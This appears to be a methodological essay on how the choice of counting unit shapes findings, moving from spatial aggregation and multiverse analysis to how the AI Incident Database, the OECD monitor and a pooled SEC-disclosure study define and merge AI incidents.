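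The best-known demonstration that a finding can depend on its units is Openshaw and Taylor's *A Million or So Correlation Coefficients* (1979). Across the 99 counties of Iowa, they found a correlation of 0.35 between the Republican share of the 1968 vote and the proportion of elderly people. They then had a computer merge the counties at random into fewer regions, thousands of times over, and recalculated the correlation each time. According to O'Sullivan and Unwin's *The Pitfalls and Potential of Spatial Data* (2010), regrouping the same county data could produce correlations anywhere from −1 to +1. Depending on the map, an analyst could have reported that older areas leaned strongly Republican or strongly the other way.

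Results that extreme were uncommon. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, notes that the correlations in the original experiment clustered at or near the county-level value. The chapter repeats the experiment on the Iowa map with artificial data, using pairs of variables with the same initial correlation and 1,000 random regroupings. For one of the pairs with the widest spreads, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 when the counties formed 45 regions and from −0.76 to 0.90 with ten. But even with ten regions, the mean was 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.26, so about two thirds of the regroupings gave a correlation between −0.04 and 0.48.

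Some of the spread comes from having few units. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlated population density with the Democratic vote in 2020 and found an almost perfect negative relationship across Idaho's congressional districts. But Idaho has only two districts, and any two points lie on a straight line. Similarly, if a coarse recount reduces an archive to a handful of AI incidents, large swings in the results are weak evidence that the choice of rule matters.

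Correlations also tend to strengthen when units merge, because averaging removes some of the scatter. In an artificial example, O'Sullivan and Unwin start with 36 map squares across which one variable explains 69% of the variation in another. Merging the squares into pairs raises this to 82% or 89%, depending on how they are paired. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson reported that the correlation between race and illiteracy in the United States was 0.20 for individuals, 0.77 for states and 0.95 for groups of states. The thesis chapter shows that the increase is not guaranteed. Still, an analyst who correlates two features of AI incidents by country should not assume that the relationship is as strong among individual incidents.

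### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have developed a more general version of these recounts. In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen et al. (2016) observe that researchers partly construct their data by excluding some cases, combining variables and dividing people into groups. Each step often has several reasonable options. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options, builds a data set from every consistent combination of them, and runs the same analysis on each.

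One example is a pair of studies by Durante and colleagues on whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes. In the first, with 275 participants, single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The *p*-value was 0.012, well below the conventional threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

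Steegen et al. identified five choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently. There were five ways to define the fertile days, two to estimate the next period, three to separate single women from those in relationships, three to handle irregular cycles, and two to handle women who were unsure of their dates. These give 180 combinations, or 120 after removing contradictory ones. Only seven of the 120 resulting data sets gave a *p*-value below 0.05, and about six would do so on average if fertility had no effect.

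The second study had 502 participants and allowed 210 combinations. The result was significant in 42% of them for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for donations. Much of the variation came from how the researchers classified one questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". When they counted women who gave this answer as single, the result for social attitudes was nearly always significant, and when they counted them as being in relationships, it never was. A clearer question would have made this decision unnecessary and cut the number of combinations by two thirds.

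The recount of the fraud archive is a small multiverse analysis, with four counting rules and two ways of weighting. As in the psychology studies, it is mainly useful for identifying which choice affects the result most, so that someone can improve the rule or collect the missing information.

The proportion of analyses that support a finding is harder to interpret than the range, because adding near-duplicate analyses can change the proportion but hardly affects the range. Fraud exceeded half in three of the eight recounts. If the analyst had listed two loose merging rules, with windows of a week and ten days, and both had kept fraud below half, the result would have been three out of ten. Deciding which analyses are different enough to count separately is itself a unitizing problem. Steegen et al. set no threshold for declaring a finding robust.

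### Which rules belong in the range

A critic could object that a wide range of results proves little if some of the units are unreasonable. Most of Openshaw and Taylor's random regions would not make a sensible map of Iowa, and anyone who dislikes a finding could count paragraphs instead of incidents and claim that the finding had failed. Steegen et al. partly agree, saying that variation across the alternatives is uninformative if one option is clearly the most appropriate.

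The analyst can meet the objection by using the purpose of the count to narrow the choice of units. Lee and colleagues argue that the best defense of a unit is a theoretical reason for choosing it, and that checking other units is second best. They consider a check against only one alternative weak evidence, because results change unpredictably from one set of borders to the next. But one alternative can be enough to show that a finding is fragile. They reanalyzed a study that had linked support for Brexit in the referendum to competition from imports. When they replaced its regions with larger ones that other researchers commonly use, the link was no longer significant in some models.

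In the fraud archive, an agency that wants to know how many perpetrators and faults it must deal with needs only the last row of the table, which gives 40% under either weighting. A ministry that wants to know what share of harmful events are fraud can ignore that row, and also the first, because counting reports measures press coverage. The two merging rules remain, and they give a range of 42% to 54%, so the ministry still can't tell whether fraud is the majority. Recording victims' names more consistently would help it more than further recounts would.

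The analyst has to narrow the choice of units before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that counting reports gives 64% can easily think of a reason to prefer reports. O'Sullivan and Unwin note that politicians have long seen the advantage of drawing electoral boundaries with the outcome in mind. They also describe Openshaw's proposal to search for the map that makes a relationship strongest and then ask why those zones produce it. This can generate useful ideas, but a relationship found this way still needs a separate test.

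Steegen et al. observe that writing down a single rule in advance stops researchers from choosing one to suit the data, but doesn't show readers what the other reasonable rules would have given. The analyst should write down the purpose, every rule that fits it, and the reason for excluding any others, and then run all the rules on the list.

Often more than one rule will remain. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, note that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. In such cases, Wong advises reporting the range of results whenever possible. An analyst working with a published count already knows the headline figure, but can still settle the list of alternatives before recalculating anything.

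## The AI Incident Database: one event or many

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 as an archive of harms and near harms involving AI. Its editors hoped it would help people avoid repeating past failures. They took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives publicly known software flaws standard numbers so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. For the archive to serve its purpose, readers need to be able to find, understand and cite each record. Records can meet those needs even if they cover unequal amounts of harm, but counting them gives each one the same weight.

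### Reports, incidents, variants and issues

In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor distinguish an event from the evidence for it. The table shows how each main type of record affects the number of incidents.

| Record | What it holds | Example | Adds to the number of incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A source document | A news story about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance | No |
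| Incident | The editors' summary of one harmful or nearly harmful event or episode | The blocking of the ambulance | Yes |
| Variant | A distinct event with the same system, and substantially similar causes and harms, as a known incident | The same robotaxi system blocks another ambulance in the same way | Not if editors file it under the first incident |
| Issue | A hazard with no qualifying event so far | A paper describing a theoretical attack on a type of model | No |

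Atherton and McGregor also set rules for which material counts. A near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event is an incident. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. Better automatic shutdowns will therefore reduce the number of recorded near harms, even if robots malfunction as often as before.

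### Deciding whether a source describes a new incident

Suppose an editor receives an article about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance. The editor first searches the archive for the company, the place and likely synonyms. If the archive already has a record of that obstruction, the editor attaches the article to it as another report. The editor does the same with a later lawsuit, a regulator's notice or a corrected list of victims, so the number of incidents stays the same.

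If the article concerns a different ambulance, the editor asks whether the same system failed for similar reasons and caused similar harm. If it did, the event may be a variant. If the actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ meaningfully, the editor creates a new incident and can mark it as related to the old one. An article that describes no qualifying event becomes an issue or stays out of the database.

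Editors rely a lot on judgment when deciding whether an event is a variant or a new incident. When the system behind either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to link the two as related incidents rather than record one as a variant of the other. Press reports often leave out technical details, so this preference tends to raise the incident count. Editors may also create a new incident if treating the event as a variant would hide distinct actors, places, institutional responses or historical importance.

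A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Separate incidents are usually better when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms. The October 2026 rule lets editors record both a campaign and an event within it when the event has, for example, a date, victim or consequence that is useful in its own right. The same report can support both records, which editors link as related, but they should not create a record for every post, image or target. If a campaign spread 200 fake videos and one of them forced a politician to resign, the rule would allow one record for the campaign and another for the resignation.

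Recent records vary in how much they cover. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026. One covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Another covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in two states. But two separate records describe scammers who used AI-generated images of a missing dog to demand money for vet bills. One is about a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, and the other is about a family in Deltona.

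Each of these decisions is defensible, because the Discord bans had one cause and the dog scams had different victims and dates. The dog scams outnumber the mistaken bans two to one when counted by incident, but the bans outnumber the scams by more than 4,000 to one when each banned user and each defrauded household counts as one.

### How the rule on variants has changed

The editors introduced variants to save labor. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints. If people reported every misidentification of a Palestinian, creating a separate incident for each would soon overwhelm the editors, who must investigate and classify every new incident. The paper proposes treating each later misidentification as a variant of the first. The third variant of incident 500,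 for example, would be numbered AIID:500.3.

In a blog post about the proposal, McGregor and colleagues predicted that the curve of recorded incidents would soon "become vertical" because of generative models. They planned to use variants to handle the surge. They also hoped to build large collections of harmful inputs and outputs that developers could use in safety tests.

The 2022 definition required "the same causative factors" and "similar harms". The current definition still requires the same system, but the causes and harms must both be "substantially similar", which relaxes the condition on causes.

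Editors' freedom to create a new incident instead of a variant matters more for counting. Under the 2022 proposal, 50 misidentifications by one checkpoint system would be one incident with 49 variants. Under the 2026 guide, editors could record some of them as separate incidents because they happened at different checkpoints or led to different official responses. The total could then be anywhere from one to 50 incidents. An analyst would have to include the variants to count repeated failures, or merge some of the incidents to count distinct problems.

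### Harms without clear edges

Written rules work best for events with a clear beginning and end and identifiable victims. Paeth and colleagues describe three situations that lack one or more of these.

Some harms have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when officials introduced the faulty algorithm and hard to say when the harm ended, since families fell into severe financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to date because they adapt and spread over years. Journalists often combine separate events into one larger story, leaving out the details an editor would need to separate them.

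Other systems fail repeatedly in much the same way. The database records some crashes involving the same vehicle models separately, but another record covers a US road-safety investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such crashes often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them. An analyst who counted records would give the investigation the same weight as a single crash.

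Harm can also be spread so widely that no individual victim is identifiable. One record concerns claims that YouTube's recommendation system showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, although the effect on society could be serious. Analysts can count this as one incident, but if they counted identifiable victims across the archive instead, harms of this kind would be left out of the total.

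In the Dutch scandal, by contrast, the affected families are identifiable, but the database has one record for the whole scandal. To see the effect of recording each family separately, suppose, with invented numbers, that sources documented 900 families and officials had first accused 300 of them in each of three years before 2022.

If the scandal is one record, the guide's dating rule gives it the date of the earliest documented harm, so it adds one incident to the first year and none to the other two. If each family has its own record, the scandal adds 300 incidents to each year. The database has fewer than 100 incidents for any year before 2022, so the scandal would account for more than 75% of the incidents in each of the three years. Each year's total would also exceed the 233 incidents recorded for 2024, and a chart of the annual totals would show a peak before 2022.

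A compensation office would need to count each family, while someone studying how governments introduce faulty algorithms would prefer one record for the whole scandal. The guide's campaign rule allows one record for the scandal and others for families whose cases had distinct consequences. This would help readers find notable cases, but the total would measure neither the number of families nor the number of faulty deployments.

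### How 750 incidents became 3,000

Confusing one type of record with another can change a count even more than a dispute over an incident's boundaries. Paeth and colleagues (2024) reported that the database held "over 750 distinct AI incidents detailed by more than 3000 indexed third-party reports". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) write in *The AI Risk Repository*, a review of published lists of AI risks, that the same database includes "over 3,000 real-world instances" in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The claim appears in both the summary and the introduction.

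The 3,000 figure almost certainly counts reports. Incident numbers had only reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, so the database can't have held 3,000 incidents earlier. Calling each report an instance of harm makes the number of incidents about four times too large.

Incidents and reports also grow at different rates. In November 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave totals of more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports. Comparing these rounded figures with those for 2024 suggests that incidents grew by about 150% and reports by about 50%. A chart in the editors' December 2022 blog post showed slightly over 400 incidents, which would put incident growth nearer 90%, still well above the growth in reports.

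The average number of reports per incident therefore fell. The totals don't show whether editors began splitting events more finely, added more events that received little coverage, or spent less time attaching follow-up stories.

Slattery and colleagues use the figure only as background, so the error doesn't affect their analysis of risks. But a reader who took the figure as the number of incidents in 2024 and compared it with the true number a year later would conclude that most of the incidents had vanished.

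### What could alter the trend

Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 in every year before 2022. Its chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it evidently counts incidents by the year they occurred, not the year editors recorded them. Editors still add incidents to past years, and Stanford HAI warns that its totals may differ from the database's current ones.

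The dates in Atherton's list suggest how large these revisions are. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, 37 have dates in 2025 and four have dates in 2024. Adding these to Stanford HAI's figures gives 399 incidents for 2025 and 237 for 2024, which raises the growth rate from 55% to 68%. This calculation appears in neither source, and it leaves out every other addition and merger since the AI Index count. But it shows that late additions can change the growth rate considerably, even if the boundary rules stay the same.

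Recording both a campaign and an event within it could inflate growth. If 10% of the 2025 records repeated harm covered by another record, and none of the 2024 records did, removing the repeats would leave 326 incidents for 2025 and reduce growth from 55% to 40%. The increase would disappear only if 129 of the 362 records for 2025, or 36%, were repeats, which seems unlikely. Paeth and colleagues described broad records of Russian disinformation campaigns in 2024, along with a separate record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, so editors were already using both levels before the 2025 increase.

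Variants have the opposite effect. If a popular chatbot's failures double and editors file the extra ones as variants of existing incidents, the annual total of incidents doesn't change, so the trend could understate the growth in repeated harm.

Changes to the rules can also affect only some of the records in a series. Atherton and McGregor apply the current guide to new incidents and those under active revision, and leave broad revision of older records to separate projects. Until editors complete those projects, annual totals may combine records made under different rules.

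The upward direction of the trend looks more certain than its rate. The OECD monitor also shows a sharp rise, but it and the AI Incident Database both depend on public reporting, and Time notes that part of the database's increase reflects greater media attention.

The editors' interests also affect which topics appear. Fourteen of the 25 records that Atherton groups under political influence operations concern Kosovo. Atherton had searched local coverage and worked backward after reports of manipulated media around an election there. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred in a country or at a company.

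In the guide, Atherton and McGregor similarly warn that the database is a selective archive that probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. They caution against using incident counts to compare product safety without a defensible measure of exposure, such as miles driven. A company may have a high count because it has a wide range of products or because of how editors applied tags. Merging two names for the same company can also change its count without any new incident, so Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they accessed the data.

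### What the CVE program's experience shows

Software security researchers faced these problems much earlier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the organizations that assign CVE numbers, which include software companies, researchers and government response teams. Under the main test, two flaws should receive different numbers if they are "independently fixable". If one flaw occurs only because of another, they share a number.

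The rules also cover uncertain cases. If an organization can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should assign one number. If the same flaw affects several products because they share code, the organization must assign only one number. If it can't tell whether they share code, it should assign several. These defaults make decisions more predictable. The AI Incident Database's guidance for uncertain editors is instead to seek review, which may produce a better decision in a particular case, but outsiders can't predict that decision from the guidance.

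The CVE Program still expects organizations to use discretion in interpreting "independently fixable" and deciding how many numbers to assign. They can merge or split entries later, and disputes go through a formal process. The program forbids applying rule changes to existing records, so a long series can mix records made under different rules, as it can in the AI Incident Database.

In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who each helped maintain a major vulnerability database, examined how such decisions affected statistics. They called the effect of different counting rules "abstraction bias." For example, one database might give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier while another gave each its own. They considered this the most common source of problems for analysts, who rarely understood why the rules differed.

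Coley (2015), who appears as Christey in the earlier paper, illustrated the point with five flaws in a web application. Three allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The other two allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser.

| Database | Entries | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection as a share of entries |
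|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| CVE | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| ISS and Bugtraq | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Secunia | 1 | One entry covers both types | One entry covers both types | Undefined |

Coley also lists ISS and Bugtraq alongside Secunia for the version with one entry. The shares in the last column are calculated from the entries in the slide. Databases that record the same flaws and types can still differ in both the total and the share.

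The choice of unit can have a large effect on published totals. Dark Reading, a security news site, found that vulnerability counts for 2012 ranged from 5,281 to 9,184 across databases, though differences in coverage probably explain part of the gap.

Analysts have also confused these units. OSVDB (2013) criticized a report by the testing company NSS Labs for treating entries in a CVE-based database as individual vulnerabilities. One CVE number can cover several vulnerabilities, so the report could undercount them. Slattery and colleagues made the opposite mistake by using a unit too small for their claim.

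Christey and Martin also describe a case that parallels the Kosovo records. In August 2008, a single researcher with a simple method for finding one type of flaw caused a large spike in the count for that type. The databases' maintainers recognized the cause, but an outsider could have mistaken the spike for a change in software security.

### The case for flexible boundaries

The AI Incident Database's editors work mainly from news stories, lawsuits and other public documents. Paeth and colleagues point out that these often omit the model, its configuration or the number of people harmed, and that even developers may lack the relevant records. If the database adopted a strict test like the CVE program's, with one incident for each separately fixable fault, its editors would often have to guess what the underlying fault was.

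A strict rule of one incident per victim would avoid that problem, but it would require thousands of almost identical records for some failures and would not work for harms to society in which no individual victim can be identified. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between studying some incidents in depth and covering every occurrence. Editors with limited staff can't do both by hand.

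These are good reasons for an archive to vary the size of its records, but weaker reasons to publish a single total without explaining what it counts. Analysts could use links between related incidents to recount the archive with campaigns merged or split, but editors use the same kind of link for incidents that merely share an actor, a lawsuit or an official response. A separate kind of link, marking one incident as part of another, would make such a recount much easier while still allowing editors to vary the size of records.

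It would also help to know how consistently editors apply the current rules. Paeth and colleagues discuss how annotators differed when they labeled incidents using a taxonomy of harms. Better definitions and examples reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Editors had already separated the incidents, so the exercise didn't test the boundaries between them.

Later analyses can inherit the same boundaries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify incidents from the database.

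Researchers could test whether editors group reports consistently by giving two editors the same sample with the incident numbers removed. Each editor would group the reports independently and mark each group as a new incident, a variant or an issue. Researchers could compare the groupings using pairwise precision and recall and the adjusted Rand index. They should report results separately for crashes, scams and campaigns, since agreement on simple crashes could hide disagreement on campaigns. The database publishes downloadable snapshots, and the guide asks editors to note unusual boundary decisions, so researchers already have a source of difficult cases.

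## Pooling three incident databases into 1,901 incidents

Combining incident databases adds another choice of units, because someone has to decide which records in different databases describe the same event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They used a language model for most of the matching.

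Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers pooled the three databases into 9,001 incidents, of which 2,230 involved an SEC-registered company that had provided or deployed the AI system. For 1,901 of these, a company had made the necessary filings before and after the incident, and the researchers checked whether the filings named the type of risk involved. They counted each of the 1,901 incidents equally in most of their percentages, so those percentages depend on how well the pooling separated one incident from another.

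### How AIAAIC and the OECD monitor form records

Anyone can submit an entry to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and reviewers check it before publication. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and is "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" (Agarwal and Nene, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). This definition includes material that other databases would leave out. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), Agarwal and Nene object to entries about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data center and industrial waste from a Microsoft data center, because no AI application caused the smog or the waste.

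The OECD monitor forms its events automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly occur, and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe only a hazard, the event is not counted as an incident.

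To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing events whose summaries most resemble the new one, and a language model checks whether any of them belong with it. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". If a victim's family sues six months after a death, the monitor could therefore count the lawsuit as a second incident.

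The method also changed partway through the series. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the version used before November 2024, in which a smaller model classified single sentences by whether they linked two names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, through an AI incident. The OECD has been reclassifying older events with the new method, so anyone comparing years needs to know how many it had reclassified when they copied the data.

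### Composite stories

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that the OECD monitor contains composite narratives, which combine many cases or describe a general pattern. They attribute this to the monitor's source, Event Registry, which groups articles about the same piece of news, whether or not it is a single harmful event. A psychologists' warning about chatbots can generate as many articles as a crash, and the monitor's later filters don't reliably remove it.

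They propose choosing the unit before counting. The analyst writes a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, to avoid mistaking increased use of a product for an increase in its danger.

One of their questions concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They also searched two incident databases for matching records, which gives several counts for the same subject. The last column and the percentages in the bottom row follow from their figures.

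| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| OECD cases without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database records | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations as a share of those at risk | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Depending on the row, either the problem grew almost tenfold or the chatbots became considerably safer per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues favor the second reading, though it has only a 59% weight in their model. The two estimates in the bottom rows depend heavily on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to other chatbots.

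Removing composites and duplicates cut the 85 OECD entries to four cases. Suicides linked to chatbots attract repeated coverage and long lawsuits, so the reduction would probably be smaller for most topics. In the AI Incident Database, only three of the 12 records for 2025 were composites. Mengesha and colleagues add that many harms never reach the news, so even a database with duplicates probably understates the amount of harm in most categories. That makes it usable as a lower bound, but doesn't make its entries comparable.

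The OECD's own trend analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, makes a more modest claim, which is only about media coverage. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of that coverage. Repeated stories are a valid part of this measure, though they would be errors in a count of incidents.

### From records to incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues adopted the AI Incident Database's principle that one harmful event or continuous episode is one incident, and that later lawsuits, fines and recalls are part of that incident. They applied this principle in several stages.

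The researchers first joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or an article's web address. This catches many duplicates with little effort, but it can also join separate incidents, because a single article can describe several and the AI Incident Database lets editors attach one report to two records. They don't explain whether a later stage could separate records joined by mistake.

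Next, a language model screened the OECD events that neither of the other databases covered, keeping only those in which harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part. The model did not apply this test to records from the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, so an AIAAIC controversy could enter the pool under a looser standard than an OECD event. Coders could later mark such a record as having harmed no one.

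The third stage grouped records into candidate clusters if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to rare words. The threshold was low, at 0.2. The language model then divided each cluster into incidents.

The researchers did not let the model merge two records from the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC at this point, because human editors had already chosen to separate them. They checked such pairs separately if their similarity was at least 0.3. The model was run once to judge whether the two records described the same incident. If the first run found a match, two more runs repeated the judgment without access to that result, and the researchers used the majority result. They used the same check for groups in different clusters that might be parts of one incident.

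This preserves an editor's deliberate choices, such as recording both a campaign and a notable event within it, but it also means the pooled data keeps each editor's choice of unit. For example, a study that found racial disparities in speech recognition systems from five companies counts as one of the 1,901 incidents because the AI Incident Database has one record for it. If five OECD entries had each covered one company, the model's instructions would have kept them separate because they involved the same harm by different actors.

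Allmendinger and colleagues report 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 from the OECD monitor, after the last stage. They don't report how many records they started with or how many remained after each earlier stage. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in about May 2026, counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards on the OECD monitor. If Allmendinger and colleagues started in September with at least that many incidents, about a third or more of them failed the screening or were merged with another record. If they also started with the hazards, the reduction was at least 58%. Neither figure shows how much of the reduction came from merging.

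### When unsure, keep records apart

The researchers told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is a good rule for a searchable collection, where a duplicate wastes little of a user's time but users may never find an incident that was wrongly merged into another record.

However, either mistake changes the total by one incident, since a missed merge adds one and a wrong merge removes one. Suppose the model is unsure about 1,000 separate pairs of records, and in 400 of them both records describe the same incident. Keeping every pair apart would make the total 400 too high, while merging every pair would make it 600 too low. The rule of keeping uncertain pairs apart gives the smaller error here, but all of its errors raise the total.

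The repeated runs shift the result in the same direction, because they check only "same" answers. Suppose, for example, that the model labels true duplicates "same" 80% of the time and different incidents "same" 10% of the time, with independent errors in each run.

| Procedure | Duplicates missed | Different incidents merged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 10% |
| Two more runs if the first answer is "same" | 23% | 2% |
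| Three runs for every pair | 10% | 3% |

The researchers' procedure (middle row) nearly eliminates wrong merges but misses slightly more duplicates than a single run would. Three runs for every pair would more than halve the missed duplicates and add few wrong merges. Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual differences are probably smaller.

Long-running stories are the most likely to appear more than once. Among records that also gave the date the harm began, the date under which the database listed the incident was a median of 117 days later. If one OECD entry covers a death and another covers a lawsuit over it four months later, the 45-day limit keeps them out of the same cluster. The later check of groups in different clusters might bring them back together, but the researchers don't report how often it did.

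Composite stories, such as round-ups and trend pieces, are also likely to inflate the total. The screening removes only stories about harm that hasn't happened, and the researchers then told the model to keep composite stories separate from other records. An OECD article that looks back on five known suicides could therefore pass the screening and be counted as a sixth incident.

Duplicates probably cluster around prominent companies too, because journalists are more likely to write about their failures repeatedly. But the model may undercount some repeated failures by treating many harms by the same system as one continuous episode.

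### What the researchers checked

Allmendinger and colleagues report no comparison between the model's grouping and a human's. The only check on grouping they describe is repeated runs, which test whether the model gives the same answer again. Krippendorff calls this stability. A model that wrongly counted a lawsuit as a new incident every time would still be stable. The researchers also did not publish how often the three runs agreed, and they did not re-examine pairs the model had judged different, which is where any missed duplicates would be.

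They tested the labels much more thoroughly. A human coder labeled 100 incidents, and the main model's labels agreed with the coder's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. A second model labeled a tenth of all incidents. Its kappa with the main model was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, 0.76 to 0.83 for who suffered the harm, and 0.66 to 0.84 for which organization had deployed the system.

Both models received each incident as a packet that already contained all its records. If two packets described the same death, both models could label each correctly, and kappa would be high even though the incident appeared twice.

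The researchers also checked, again taking the incidents as given, whether the filings described the harms they were matched with. In 89 of 94 sampled cases, a passage in the company's filing described the kind of harm that had occurred, though almost half of those passages were general statements about the company's AI.

As with the AI Incident Database, researchers could have two people group a sample of the original records by hand and compare their groupings with the model's. The sample should include records more than 45 days apart, or it would miss the most likely duplicates.

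### Which findings depend on the merging

The paper's main result is that companies disclosed the risk type of about half the incidents. In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), no company involved named the risk type either before the incident or in its next regular filing. In 845 cases (44.5%), a company named it both times. In 99 cases companies named it only afterwards, and in seven they named it only before the incident.

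Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face and leave out harms to the public that cost the companies little.

Looser merging would remove duplicates, but it would change these shares only if the proportion of duplicates differed between disclosed and undisclosed incidents. The table shows what the shares would be if a fifth of the incidents in only one of those groups were duplicates. The fifth is arbitrary, and the last two columns are calculations from the published figures, not results from the paper.

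| Share of incidents never disclosed | Published | A fifth of disclosed incidents are duplicates | A fifth of undisclosed incidents are duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| System failures | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Social system harms | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Incidents in 2022 | 68% | 73% | 63% |
| Incidents in the first half of 2026 | 26% | 31% | 22% |

Duplicate records are very unlikely to explain the contrast between system failures and social system harms. Companies disclosed the risk type for only four of the 169 social system harms. For the undisclosed share to fall to 90%, the other 165 records would have to describe only 36 distinct incidents, with no duplicates among the four.

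The fall in the undisclosed share between 2022 and 2026 is also fairly secure. Duplicates could bring the 2026 share back up to 68% only if they made up about five in six of that year's disclosed incidents and none of the undisclosed ones. The researchers count about 70 disclosed incidents per quarter in the first half of 2026, up from about 20 in 2021. This rise is less certain, because it is a change in totals and could partly reflect more repeated coverage of the same incidents.

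It is unclear whether disclosed or undisclosed incidents are the majority, since 950 were never disclosed and 944 were disclosed by the next filing. Removing a few duplicates from one side could change the answer. Looser merging might raise the undisclosed share. A separate entry for a lawsuit has a later date than the original harm, and companies disclosed far more AI risks after 2022. Merging that entry with the one for the harm would usually move the incident back to the earlier date, when the company was less likely to have disclosed the risk. In a related result, the undisclosed share fell from 50% to 47% when the researchers dated every incident by its database record instead of by the start of the harm.

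Stricter merging would split broad incidents into smaller ones and could move the main result further. For example, one undisclosed incident is about changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%, and an analyst could count each outlet separately. If every undisclosed social system harm became ten incidents and nothing else changed, the undisclosed share of all incidents would rise from 50% to 72%. Splitting an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot into individual crashes would usually lower that share, because Tesla had already disclosed the risk type in 93% of its incidents.

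Allmendinger and colleagues tested other choices, including how to date incidents and how finely to divide the types of risk. When they replaced their 24 risk types with seven broad domains, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot output then counted as disclosing harm to the information ecosystem. They did not repeat the analysis with a different grouping of records. Others could do so using the published instructions, for example by extending the 45-day limit or telling the model to merge uncertain pairs. The data also includes identifiers for which database each incident came from, so a simpler first step would be to recalculate the shares without the incidents that appear only on the OECD monitor.

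## Counting AI scheming incidents from social media posts

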